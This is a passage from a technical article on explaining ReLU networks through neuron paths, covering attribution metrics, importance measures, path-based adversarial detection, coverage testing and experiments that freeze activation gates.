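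The effect of widening a path depends on the depth. With a small depth, a narrow path is enough, and widening it makes the picture worse because it adds neurons that are less relevant. With a large depth, widening the path can raise the insertion score.

Part of the difference between the two metrics may come from the shape of the maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that insertion favours spread-out maps, which bring in useful secondary details early, while deletion favours sharp ones. It argues that deletion is preferable because the first altered images are still close to the real one. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that patch size, replacement values and class also affect the results.

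### Foxes, huskies and a mantis in prison

Lim and colleagues use the same method to split one explanation into several by building a separate path back from each neuron it keeps in the last hidden layer. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another an ear. For a photograph of two huskies, each path highlighted one dog. Lim and colleagues assume that neurons near the output stand for features such as a fox's eye. The pictures fit that assumption, but they are a few selected examples, and the researchers did not check whether the same neuron responds to the eyes of other foxes.

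They also counted how often the method chose each neuron across the images of a class. In the two layers they plot, it chose some neurons for almost every image and others hardly ever, and the most frequently chosen neurons differed even between huskies and red foxes. Each class therefore seems to have characteristic neurons, which is partly to be expected because the method selects neurons that favour that class over the others.

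The most useful example is a photograph of a mantis that the network mislabelled "prison", with "mantis" ranked second. The picture for "prison" highlighted the background, which looks like bars, and the picture for "mantis" highlighted a different region. This suggests that the background may have caused the mistake, which one could test by replacing it and running the network again.

### What a good score leaves open

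Insertion and deletion cannot settle the disagreement over x2. At (1, 4), the full map scores x1 at −2 and x2 at 0, while {h1, h3} scores them at −1 and 4. Both rank x2 first, so they would add or remove the inputs in the same order and get identical results on both metrics. The metrics don't use the sizes of the scores, so they can't measure whether the scores account for the output.

A picture can score well without depending much on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation discards negative values at every ReLU during the backward pass. In Lim and colleagues' VGG-16 test, it had an insertion score of 0.920, compared with 0.883 for the exact affine map. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that its pictures, like those of several related methods, do not depend on the parameters of the later layers.

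Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a reason. Without biases, a neuron is on only if its weights point broadly in the same direction as the input. Positive and negative multiples of these weights partly cancel, but the positive multiples alone add up to something close to the input. Zheng and colleagues prove this for one large hidden layer with random weights. Keeping only the positive multiples therefore gives a clear picture of the object even when the network is untrained.

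Lim and colleagues' method also drops opposing terms, but it selects neurons separately for each class, and its pictures for "mantis" and "prison" differ. The later layers therefore have some effect on its pictures. Lim and colleagues did not test whether randomising the weights changes the pictures.

A high insertion score also doesn't guarantee a correct account of the neuron paths, because an image with most of its pixels missing may reach the same label through different neurons. Zhang and McMillan (2025) demonstrated this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* by adjusting pictures directly to maximise insertion. On VGG-16 with ImageNet, these pictures scored 0.729, while the best established method scored 0.487. They then found a set of channels (groups of neurons that detect one pattern across the image) whose removal at least halved the class's probability on the original image. With those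 channels switched off, the optimised pictures kept 79% of their insertion score, compared with 36% to 42% for the other methods tested on VGG-16.

Zhang and McMillan say that this test ranks methods but does not certify any, partly because switching channels off can put a network into an unnatural state. Lim and colleagues did not optimise their pictures for insertion, so the same failure need not apply to them. But they ran no comparable check, and their scores do not show that the network used the chosen neurons when it processed the partly restored images.

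### Is it fair to leave out the evidence against?

Lim and colleagues argue that the full affine map mixes evidence for and against the answer, and that a path chosen for the predicted class gives a more consistent explanation. But the network itself uses both kinds of evidence. At (1, 4), for example, h2 lowers the output from 4 to 3. The chosen path is consistent because the method removes the neurons that lower the score for that class.

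Whether that is acceptable depends on what someone wants to know. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that find the parts of a language model responsible for a task, distinguish two goals that researchers often confuse. One is to find the parts that help produce an answer, and the other is to find every part with a strong effect, including those that work against it. They consider both goals valid and measure them separately, starting from the same ratio:

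```
        (result with only the chosen parts) − (result with no parts)
ratio = ------------------------------------------------------------
             (result of the full network) − (result with no parts)
```

We can get a rough version in the example by setting every neuron we leave out to 0. Keeping only h1 and h3 gives y = 4, keeping nothing gives −1, and the full network gives 3, so the ratio is (4 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 5/4 = 1.25. A ratio above 1 scores well on the measure for helpful parts. On the measure for the full algorithm, this ratio is an error of 0.25, because the chosen parts give a stronger "yes" than the full network.

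*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that the second measure penalises methods for correctly finding parts with negative effects, because including those parts early lowers the ratio.

By the same distinction, a path chosen for "fox" reasonably shows which parts of the picture support that label. Explaining why the network output "prison" rather than "mantis" requires the evidence for both labels, which Lim and colleagues' pair of pictures partly provides. The path for one label is not a faithful account of the whole decision, or a faithful prediction of what happens when the input changes.

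The method can fail badly, as it does at the input (2.75, 5), where y = −0.5 and the network outputs "no". For "yes", the method again returns the path {h1, h3}, with the same coefficients as at (1, 4), so the path gives no sign that the network's output was "no". For "no", it returns an empty path, because h3 contributes 0.5 towards "yes" and fails the threshold. The "no" depends on the output's bias of −1, which the scores leave out. An empty path is less likely in a large network, which has many neurons in its last hidden layer, but the scores still omit the output biases.

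It is possible to keep the two sides apart without discarding either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced a method called DeepLIFT, tracks positive and negative contributions separately. DeepLIFT was also the one method in Sixt and colleagues' comparison whose pictures did depend on the later layers. For the example network, a two-sided explanation takes one line per input:

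| Input | Through h1 | Through h2 | Later biases | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 (yes) |
| (2.75, 5) | 2.25 | −3.75 | 1 | −0.5 (no) |

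## How is the importance of neurons and paths measured?

A contribution measures how much of the output came through a particular route. When people ask whether a neuron is important, they often want to know what the output would have been without it, which a contribution does not measure.

### Four measures on the example

Researchers mostly use four measures, which are easiest to compare on single neurons:

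- *Activation times gradient* is the neuron's value multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with that value.
- *Removal* sets the neuron's value to 0, runs the rest of the network again and subtracts the new output from the original one.
- The *Shapley value*, used earlier for inputs, is here a neuron's average effect over all orders of adding the neurons in its layer.
- A *learned gate* is an adjustable multiplier on the neuron's value. An optimiser looks for the smallest multipliers that keep the network's output the same. (This is separate from the neuron's own on/off gate.)

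| Measure | h1 at (1, 4) | h2 at (1, 4) | h3 at (1, 4) | h1 at (4, 5) | h2 at (4, 5) | h3 at (4, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation times gradient | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Removal | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Learned gate | 0.49 | 0 | 1.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 4), removing h1 lowers y from 3 to 0, and removing h2 raises it to 4. The first three measures agree because h3 stays active no matter which first-layer neurons are removed, so the network behaves like a single affine map throughout.

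The learned gates m1, m2 and m3 turn the network into y = m3·ReLU(m1·h1 − m2·h2 + 2) − 1. The table lists the gate values with the smallest sum that still give y = 3. Here m2 is 0 because h2 only lowers the output. At (4, 5) all three gates can be 0, because the output is still −1 without any neurons.

### Paths that were blocked

At (4, 5), the measures give different results for h2. Removing h2 changes y from −1 to 2, which turns the "no" into a "yes". Yet its gradient score is 0, because h3 is off and a small change in h2 doesn't turn it on. No neuron path is active for this input. The path through h1 would have produced a "yes" if h2 hadn't blocked it. A list of active paths shows what reached the output but not why other paths were blocked.

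None of the measures gives h3 any importance at (4, 5), although the answer is "no" only because h3 is off. This is because setting a neuron to 0 has no effect if it is already 0. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) prove in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that a neuron that is off always has a Shapley value of zero within its layer. They take this to mean that such neurons do not contribute to the output. That follows if 0 stands for "nothing there", but it leaves out decisions that depend on a neuron staying off. Detecting those decisions would require turning the neuron on.

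Removal can also miss neurons that back each other up. For example, when neurons a and b both equal 1, the output y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) is 1. It stays at 1 if only one neuron is removed, so each has a removal score of 0. Removing both lowers the output to 0. The Shapley value splits this joint effect equally, giving each neuron ½.

As with inputs, computing exact Shapley values takes too much computation for a real network. Khakzar and colleagues approximate them by scaling all the values in a layer from 0 up to their actual size and averaging the gradient along the way. At (4, 5), h3 is on for the first half of this process, so h1 scores 0.5 and h2 scores −2.5. In this case, the approximation equals the exact Shapley values. Their faster alternative estimates the effect of removing a neuron as activation times gradient. For h2, it would estimate 0 when the true effect is 3.

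*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* applies the same averaging to neuron paths. The method moves the input along a straight line from a baseline and adds up each path's effect at every step. From (0, 0) to (4, 5), h3 is on for the first three quarters of the line. The paths through h1 receive a total of 0.75 and those through h2 receive −2.75, which add up to −2, the change in y from 1 to −1. Paths that are blocked at the end can therefore still receive a score. The scores depend on the baseline. If the line starts at (4, 6), h3 is off throughout and every path scores 0.

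The paper used this measure to investigate a neuron in a digit classifier that was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for 3, because the effects of its paths largely cancelled out. The paper also reports that a small fraction of the paths closely reproduces the neuron's effects. This fraction is about 100 times smaller than the fraction of later neurons needed, but there are far more paths than neurons, so the number of items to inspect is similar.

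The paper finds the strongest paths without listing them all by searching among partial paths. For each partial path, the search computes an upper limit on the contribution of any complete path that begins with it, and it always extends the one with the highest limit. Once a complete path contributes more than every remaining limit, no unexamined path can be stronger. On a laptop, the search handled a network with 12 layers of 128 neurons and about 10^28 neuron paths. The running time grew in proportion to the number of paths requested, though this is not guaranteed for every network.

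### Learned gates and critical routing paths

Wang, Su and colleagues introduced one version of learned gates in 2018, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. They attached a learned gate to each of about 4,000 channels in VGG-16, and then for each image adjusted the gates to minimise:

```
difference between new and original probabilities  +  0.05 × (sum of learned gates)
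```

All the gates start at 1 and can take values from 0 to 10. After 30 steps, the method keeps the best set of gates that leaves the predicted label unchanged. The channels with gates above 0 form the image's *critical data routing path*. This part of the network contains many neuron paths, but it leaves out most channels, so it is not an execution path.

On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, these paths contained 13.51% of the channels on average. They gave the same predicted labels as the full network, as the method requires. The correct label was among the top five predictions for 88.54% of images, compared with 89.99% for the full network. Two simpler methods removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations, 2% at a time, and about 89% of the channels remained when the label changed. But these methods stop at the first change of label and can't amplify the remaining channels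 to compensate for those removed.

Images with similar paths often looked alike. Among images of tench, a kind of fish, one cluster showed the fish from the side and another showed anglers holding their catch. Human judges found groups based on paths more consistent than groups based on ordinary activations in 52% of comparisons, and less consistent in 22%.

Wang and colleagues also used the paths to detect adversarial images, which someone has changed slightly to make the network give a wrong label. The path of an adversarial image resembled that of the original in the early layers, but moved towards the typical path for the wrong label in later layers. A classifier trained on the learned gates distinguished adversarial images from normal ones with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.92.

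### Effective paths

Learning the gates took 106 seconds per image on AlexNet, an older photograph classifier. Qiu, Leng and colleagues (2019) proposed a faster method in *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*. They took the idea from path profiling, in which a compiler records which sequences of instructions a program runs most often. Their method works backwards from the predicted label:

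1. Multiply each value entering the label's output neuron by its weight.
2. Keep the smallest set of these products that adds up to at least half of the output neuron's value.
3. Do the same for every neuron kept, layer by layer, back to the input.

The neurons and connections that remain form the *effective path*. For (1, 4) in the example, the method keeps h3, then h1, because h1 supplies 3 of h3's 4 units, and then x2. This leaves one neuron path, x2 → h1 → h3 → y. The path starts at x2 even though x2 has no net effect on the output, because the method ignores the opposing route through h2. For (4, 5) the method keeps nothing, so, like the gradient, it cannot show what h2 blocked.

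An effective path is a list of neurons and connections, so Qiu and colleagues could merge the paths of all correctly classified training images of each label into one path. In a small digit classifier, about half of the connections in either of two digits' paths were typically in both. The digit 1 overlapped least with the others, and 5 and 8 overlapped most. Even the merged path for all training images contained only 14% to 42% of the connections in the five networks they measured.

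To detect adversarial images, Qiu and colleagues checked how many of an image's connections belonged to the combined path of its predicted label. For normal digits it was almost all of them, and for adversarial ones it was usually fewer. They also checked the overlap with the second-ranked label, which for an adversarial image is often the correct one. A simple weighted sum of these overlaps gave the following results against five attacks:

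| Network | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 0.91 to 0.95 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.82 to 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.82 to 0.89 |

The detector generalised better to attacks missing from its training data than critical data routing paths did. It needed only the last few layers, and processing them took 0.43 seconds per image on AlexNet.

These results show that adversarial images leave traces in the paths, but not that the neurons on a path caused the decision, since a detector can use any difference between normal and adversarial images. The attackers also weren't trying to avoid this detector. Qiu and colleagues mention that an earlier defence, MagNet, failed when attackers made slightly larger changes.

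### Pruning can create a path that was never used

Wang and colleagues' method prunes a network to find a small part that gives the same answer as the whole. Khakzar and colleagues objected that such a part may work differently from the full network. Removing a neuron changes the totals in later layers, which can turn on neurons that were off. In the example at (4, 5), removing h2 turns on h3. In a large network, the label the pruned version gives an image can come from neurons that were off for that image in the full network.

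To show how many inactive neurons pruning can keep, they designed a method that never removes a neuron while it is off. When they ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 photographs and kept 10% of the neurons, about 69% of the kept neurons had been off in the original network. Because they designed the method to favor such neurons, this result shows what pruning permits rather than what it usually does. With Wang and colleagues' method, about 8% of the selected neurons had been off. The figure was higher when the learned gates started at random values, which suggests that starting them at 1 kept the method close to the neurons that the image had activated.

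Khakzar and colleagues rank neurons by their contribution, using either activation times gradient or the averaged gradient, and keep the highest-scoring ones. Both scores are 0 for any neuron that is off. On a photograph of a bird, the top neuron in the last convolutional layer responded to birds' eyes. The top neurons from most of the pruning methods were unrelated to the image, but Wang and colleagues' method, with gates starting at 1, found one that responded to feathers.

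To see which pixels a pathway depends on, they hold all the other neurons at their original values and compute the gradient through the pathway. In the example at (1, 4), the gradient through {h1, h3} is −1 for x1 and 1 for x2, the same coefficients that Lim and colleagues get for their path. Holding h2 at 1 also gives the correct output of 3, whereas removing h2 gives 4. But like Lim and colleagues' path, the gradient does not predict how the full network responds to a change in x2.

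The resulting maps of important pixels changed when Khakzar and colleagues randomised the network's weights, as a faithful explanation should. They also deleted the most important pixels, retrained the network on the damaged images and measured how much accuracy it lost. In this test, scoring neurons did much better than applying the same formulas directly to pixels, and about as well as GradCAM, an established method that produces coarser maps.

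### How to test a chosen path

If a path accounts for a decision, the network should give the same answer with only that path (sufficiency) and a different answer without it (necessity). Here are all the pairs of neurons in the example, tested at (1, 4):

| Pair | Output with only this pair | Output without this pair |
|---|---|---|
| h1, h3 | 4 (yes) | −1 (no) |
| h2, h3 | 0 (no) | −1 (no) |
| h1, h2 | −1 (no) | 1 (yes) |

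Only {h1, h3} passes both tests. The pair {h2, h3} passes the necessity test even though h2 works against the "yes", because removing h3 alone changes the answer. Two of the three pairs pass that test, so passing it is weak evidence that a pair is important. For the same reason, a path in a real network should be compared with random sets of the same number of neurons, preferably with the same number in each layer. The pair {h1, h3} is also larger than it needs to be, since h3 alone gives y = 1, which is still a "yes".

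Wang and colleagues tested whether the channels with the largest learned gates were necessary by switching them off. Switching off the top 1% of each path, or about five channels in the whole network, reduced accuracy by 33.84%. Switching off five random channels would probably reduce accuracy far less, but they compared only against other channels on the path and other pruning methods, not against random sets.

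*Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) ran a sufficiency test. In the higher layers, it kept only the 10% of neurons that mattered for one label, then used the reduced network to decide whether an image had that label. The reduced networks recognised 98.6% of the images with the label but also accepted 11.0% of the others. If one image in ten had the label, about half of the accepted images would not have it.

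Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) ran both tests in *NPC*. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the score for the predicted label among the neurons of each layer. In each layer, their *critical decision path* contains the neurons with the largest positive shares, enough to account for a set proportion of the score. Xie and colleagues then set either the path or all the other neurons to zero:

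| Network and data | Neurons on the path, average per layer | Labels changed without the path | Labels changed without the other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

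The contrast is especially striking because the path is smaller than the rest of the network in every case, but some of it comes from how Xie and colleagues choose the path. They select only neurons that support the label, so the remaining neurons include all those that oppose it. Removing the opposing neurons tends to make the network more certain of its answer, just as removing h2 at (1, 4) raises y to 4, while removing the path leaves them in place. A fairer test of whether the path explains the decision would also measure how well it reproduces the scores of the other labels.

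Removing only part of the path gave much less uniform results. Removing the most relevant fifth changed 97.94% of labels on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10, but only 9.13% on the 12-layer network, where removing the whole path changed every label. Xie and colleagues conclude that every neuron on the 12-layer network's paths matters. The result could also mean that the neurons are redundant, so that removing any fifth of them has little effect.

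Removal can also push a network into states that it never enters normally. In the example, no input turns off both h2 and h3, but the test "without h2, h3" in the table does, so the output of −1 there describes only the altered network. Setting thousands of neurons to zero in a large network will usually create such a state. If the label then changes, the path may have been necessary, or the later layers may only have received values unlike any that occurred in training.

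Khakzar and colleagues hold the unselected neurons at their original values, which avoids unusual states at the input itself but can't test what happens without those neurons. Retraining after the removal helps the network adjust, but the result then applies to a new network. Comparing a path with random sets of equal size also helps, because random removals create unusual states too. If removing the path does much more damage, the unusual states are less likely to be the whole explanation.

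### Paths as a measure of testing

Software testers use coverage to estimate how thoroughly they have tested a program, for example by counting how many of its lines or branches the tests have run. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) explain in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* that high coverage suggests the tests have exercised more of the program's behaviour, so undetected bugs are less likely.

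Line coverage is useless for a neural network because every input runs the same lines of code. *DeepXplore* (2017) instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the percentage of neurons that at least one test input activates above a chosen threshold. All 10,000 MNIST test images together covered 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three classifiers of handwritten digits.

High neuron coverage can be reached with very little testing, as the example network shows. With a threshold of 0, the single input (1, 4) activates all three neurons, so one test achieves 100% coverage. But that test follows only one of the six possible execution paths and never produces a "no". In programming terms, neuron coverage measures whether each if-statement has taken its "on" branch at least once. It doesn't measure whether the "off" branches or combinations of branches have been tested. Covering every execution path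 would be far more thorough, but it is impossible in a large network, where almost every input follows a different path.

Researchers have proposed many measures in between. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) review them in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* and provide a tool, DNNCov, that computes them. One measure divides each neuron's range of training values into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another, as defined in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), counts the neurons that at least one test pushes above their highest training value.

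*Sign-sign coverage* comes closest to addressing the problem of blocked paths. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes it as measuring whether a change in one neuron's sign independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. The example shows this when the input changes from (1, 2) to (4, 5), because h1 stays on while h2 switches on and h3 switches off.

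Several studies found that coverage can be misleading. One is *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). Xie and colleagues cite two others. Harel-Canada and colleagues found no strong or positive link between neuron coverage and the number of defects found, how natural the test inputs were, or how evenly the outputs were spread over the labels. Li and colleagues found that existing measures could not reliably distinguish test sets of natural images with different error rates.

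Xie and colleagues replied with a coverage measure based on their critical decision paths. They group the training images of each label by path and build a typical path for each group. They then compare each test image's path with the typical paths for its predicted label, layer by layer, and sort the similarity scores into 200 ranges. Coverage is the proportion of ranges that contain at least one score from the test set. A second version compares the activation values along the path.

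The path measures rose more steadily than the alternatives when 1% to 10% of a set of 1,000 correctly handled images were replaced with misclassified or adversarial ones. They also followed the spread of outputs more closely. In test sets of 100 images, the average correlation was 0.612 for the version based on path similarity and between −0.1 and 0.1 for neuron coverage. The path-based correlation ranged from −0.055 on one network to 0.989 on another. With 500 images, the path-based average rose to 0.871.

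Some of this correlation follows from how coverage is defined. Each test image can fill only the ranges that belong to its predicted label, so with ten labels, a test set that produces a single label can't exceed 10% coverage. A tester who wants varied outputs could count the labels instead. The experiment with added errors is better evidence, because it shows that errors tend to follow unusual paths. But it doesn't show that searching for unusual paths would find more errors than running the same number of randomly chosen tests.

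The idea remains in use despite these doubts. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) argues from the analogy with code, where covering more statements makes testers more likely to find a fault. This reasoning is weaker for networks. A fault in code often sits in a particular line, and running that line gives a tester a chance to notice it, whereas a network's error can come from the combined effect of many neurons, each of which the tests have already activated many times.

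## How much of what a network learns is held in its activation patterns?

In the removal tests, researchers take parts out of a trained network and record what stops working. They can also keep one part of what training produced, discard the rest and train again. If the network regains its accuracy with its original gates but new weights, the gates must have held much of what it had learned.

In an ordinary ReLU network, the weights determine which neurons are on, and therefore which neuron paths are active. They also determine how much each active path contributes. The experiment requires separating these two effects.

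### Path features and path values

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) first separates the activation pattern from the weights mathematically. For a fully connected network without biases, it defines two lists with one entry per neuron path. In the *neural path feature* of an input, a path's entry is the input value where the path starts if the path is active, and 0 otherwise. In the *neural path value*, the entry is the product of the weights along the path. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the network's output.

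Take the example network without its biases:

```
h1 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h3 = ReLU(h1 − h2)
y  = h3
```

The input (−1, 4) turns on all three neurons, and (−3, 1) turns on h1 and h3 only:

| Neuron path | Value | Feature at (−1, 4) | Feature at (−3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → h3 → y | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| x2 → h1 → h3 → y | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| x1 → h2 → h3 → y | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| x2 → h2 → h3 → y | −1 | 4 | 0 |
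| Output | | 2 | 4 |

Multiplying the matching entries of the two feature columns and adding the products gives (−1)·(−3) + 4·1 = 7. This is the *neural path kernel* of the two inputs, which measures how similar they are in the paths they use.

One can compute the kernel without listing any paths. A path adds to the sum only if it is active for both inputs, and it then adds the product of the two input values where it starts. In a fully connected network, every input unit feeds the same hidden neurons, so the same number of shared active paths starts at each one. The kernel is therefore the dot product of the inputs times that number. A shared active path passes through one neuron per layer that is on for both inputs, so the number is itself a product:

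```
K(x, x') = (x · x') × (neurons on for both in layer 1)
                    × …
                    × (neurons on for both in the last hidden layer)
```

Here the dot product is 3 + 4 = 7 and each layer has one neuron that is on for both inputs, so the result is again 7. For (−1, 4) paired with itself, the kernel is 17 × 2 × 1 = 34.

In a deep network, the multiplication magnifies small differences. Suppose two inputs each turn on 64 neurons in each of four layers, and 48 of the 64 are the same. The inputs share three quarters of their active neurons in every layer but less than a third of their active paths, because (3/4)^4 is about 0.32. If they share no active neurons in any one of the layers, the kernel is zero.

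Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that this kernel governs learning in one idealised case. Fix the gates, and start every weight at +σ or −σ with equal probability, independently of the gates. How far does a small training step on one input move the output for another? Each weight affects the output through all the paths that contain it, so the answer is a sum over pairs of paths. Pairs of different paths have random signs and tend to cancel. As the layers become infinitely wide (with σ shrinking to match), only the pairs that match a path with itself remain, and the answer approaches

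```
d × σ^(2(d−1)) × K(x, x')
```

where d is the number of layers of weights. The factor d appears because each path can change through any of its d weights. A real ReLU network does not meet these conditions, since its gates depend on the same weights that training adjusts.

### Freezing the gates and retraining the weights

For the experiments, Lakshminarayanan and Singh use two networks of the same shape. The first runs normally and supplies the gates. The second has its own weights, and each of its neurons passes on its total or a zero according to the gate of the matching neuron in the first. The second network always starts from random weights and learns the task. The first can be:

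- a random network that never learns (random gates);
- a frozen copy of a trained ReLU network (learned gates);
- a network that learns at the same time as the second, with smooth gates so that training can adjust them.

The table gives test accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last column is the improvement of frozen learned gates over random gates, as a proportion of the improvement of an ordinary ReLU network over random gates.

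| Network, data and training method | Random gates | Learned gates, frozen | Gates learned alongside | Ordinary ReLU | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | 95.85 | 97.10 | 97.86 | 97.85 | 63% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | 96.02 | 97.82 | 98.22 | 98.14 | 85% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, SGD | 58.92 | 63.06 | 63.21 | 67.02 | 51% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10, Adam | 64.86 | 71.40 | 69.45 | 72.43 | 86% |
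| Convolutional with averaging, CIFAR-10, SGD | 67.36 | 78.52 | 74.57 | 78.90 | 97% |
| Convolutional with averaging, CIFAR-10, Adam | 67.09 | 79.68 | 77.12 | 80.32 | 95% |

(SGD and Adam are two standard procedures for adjusting weights. "With averaging" means that the network averages each channel over the whole image before its final layers.)

Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its gates. The last two rows fit this conclusion, but the third does not, because there the learned gates recover only half of what training the gates added.

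The conclusion also depends on what one counts as learned. Random gates with trained weights already reach 67% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%, and about 96% on MNIST. Fiat and colleagues had earlier tested the opposite hypothesis, that ReLU networks succeed mainly because their weights are trained, not their gates. With one hidden layer, on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, the ordinary ReLU network was only marginally better than one with random gates. The two sets of results are compatible, because random gates are nearly good enough on an easy task, while learned gates can add more than ten percentage points on CIFAR-10.

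The gates cannot exist without the weights, because the frozen network needs all its learned weights to determine which neurons are on. The experiment discards the learned path values, and the second network learns new ones from the same labelled images. The result shows that many different sets of path values work about equally well once the gates are good. It does not show that one could read the label off the gates without further training.

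In another experiment, the gates became more useful as training went on. Lakshminarayanan and Singh trained the convolutional network with averaging for 60 passes through CIFAR-10 and copied its gates every ten passes. New weights trained on the gates from pass 10 reached 72% accuracy, and accuracy rose with every later copy, to 79.43% for pass 60. An exact kernel method that imitates an infinitely wide convolutional network, whose gates barely change in training, scores 77.43%. Ordinary networks may therefore beat that method because they learn their gates.

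### Networks whose gates are linear tests

In a ReLU network, even a single neuron path can be active at two inputs but inactive somewhere between them. In the original example, with its biases, the path x2 → h2 → h3 → y is active at (2, 8) and (6, −1) but not at their midpoint (4, 3.5), because the boundary where h3 switches on or off is bent. Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, give a one-input network with a path that is active between 0.5 and 1.5 and again between 2.5 and 3.5, but inactive in between.

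They remove this complication by computing the gates with a network that has no ReLUs. Its totals are affine functions of the input at every depth, so each gate depends only on which side of one flat boundary the input is on. A second set of weights supplies the path values, as in the frozen-gate experiments, but here both sets are trained. If we build the example this way, h3 is active exactly when 6 − 2·x1 > 0, whatever h1 and h2 do. The path through h2 and h3 is then active exactly where x1 + x2 > 4 and x1 < 3. In general, a path through four hidden layers is active where the input satisfies four linear inequalities, so this region is always convex.

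Yadav and colleagues compared these networks on CIFAR-10, using a five-layer convolutional design:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 96.3% | 72.17% |
| Linear gates | 85.3% | 73.2% |
| Linear gates, constant in place of the image | 84.9% | 72.2% |
| No gates (a deep linear network) | 42.3% | 40.79% |

The simpler gates did not lower test accuracy here, though the ReLU network fit its training images much better. In larger ResNet-type networks, linear gates did slightly worse than ReLU.

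The third row is the most direct evidence that gates can carry the information a network needs. In that version, the second set of weights receives a list of ones instead of the image. Each active path then contributes a fixed amount, so the image can affect the output only by turning gates on and off. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point. In an ordinary ReLU network, the paths also carry the pixel values, so this result doesn't show how much such a network relies on its gates.

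Yadav and colleagues also followed the gates during training on a small artificial task. The inputs were points on a circle, and the target varied quickly on one half and slowly on the other. A network with random, fixed linear gates needed more than 2,000 training steps to reach an error that a ReLU network and a network with learned linear gates reached much sooner. In both of these faster networks, many more paths became active on the slowly varying half. Yadav and colleagues hypothesize that ReLU networks learn features in much the same way as their simpler model, by placing boundaries around regions where the target is smooth.

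### When do the patterns settle?

If the gates hold much of what a network learns, they might stop changing before the weights do. In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) measured the average change in the weights after every batch of training examples, along with the fraction of gates that flipped on a fixed set of validation inputs. They smoothed each curve, rescaled it to run from about 0 to 1, and averaged its height over all of training. They then divided the average for weights by the average for gates. The ratio is above 1 if gate changes die down sooner.

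| Type of network | Training runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.71 to 1.23 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 1.12 to 3.6 |
| Transformer (gates in its ReLU layers only) | 7 | 1.7 to 12 |

The 18 ratios average 3.85, and the abstract describes the result as gate changes decaying three times earlier. That description is loose, because half of the ratios are below 3 and the fully connected networks show almost no lead. Pérez-Corral and colleagues also caution that the ratio compares cumulative change and does not measure when anything settles.

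Some of the largest ratios may be due more to the weights than to the gates. For GPT-2, a language model, the weight curve's average height was 0.97, so the weight changes stayed close to their maximum throughout. The training procedure, a variant of Adam, rescales its steps, and the researchers deliberately did not reduce the step size over time. Under those conditions, the weights can keep moving even when the network is not learning much.

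The measure also compares each batch only with the one before, so even a small fraction of flips per batch can add up to a very different pattern after thousands of batches. This is a plausible concern because, in Lakshminarayanan and Singh's copies, the gates from pass 10 of 60 provided only about 40% of the eventual gain over random gates. A direct test would compare each intermediate pattern with the final one.

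Pérez-Corral and colleagues also prove that, for almost every setting of the weights and almost every input, a small enough change to the weights does not change the input's activation pattern. This is equally true at the start and end of training, so it cannot explain why flips become rarer.

*GLAI* (Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method based on the early settling of activation patterns. A reduced-size ReLU network first trains normally until its patterns have largely settled. The method then freezes the gates, rewrites the network as a sum over neuron paths and trains only the values of those paths. With the gates fixed, the output is linear in the path values, which makes the remaining training easier. Across six experimental settings, this was on average 1.92 times as fast as training a conventional network with about as many parameters, with equal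 or better accuracy.

The speed-up requires patterns that are good enough for the task, even if they are not final. This helps explain how it is possible when the gates of the fully connected networks in the table settled hardly any sooner than their weights. The tasks also make freezing the patterns easier. Mestre and colleagues used the method for small blocks, such as a classifier on top of a large, fixed, pretrained network that had already done most of the feature learning. They leave applying the method throughout a transformer to future work.

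### Softening the gates on the way back

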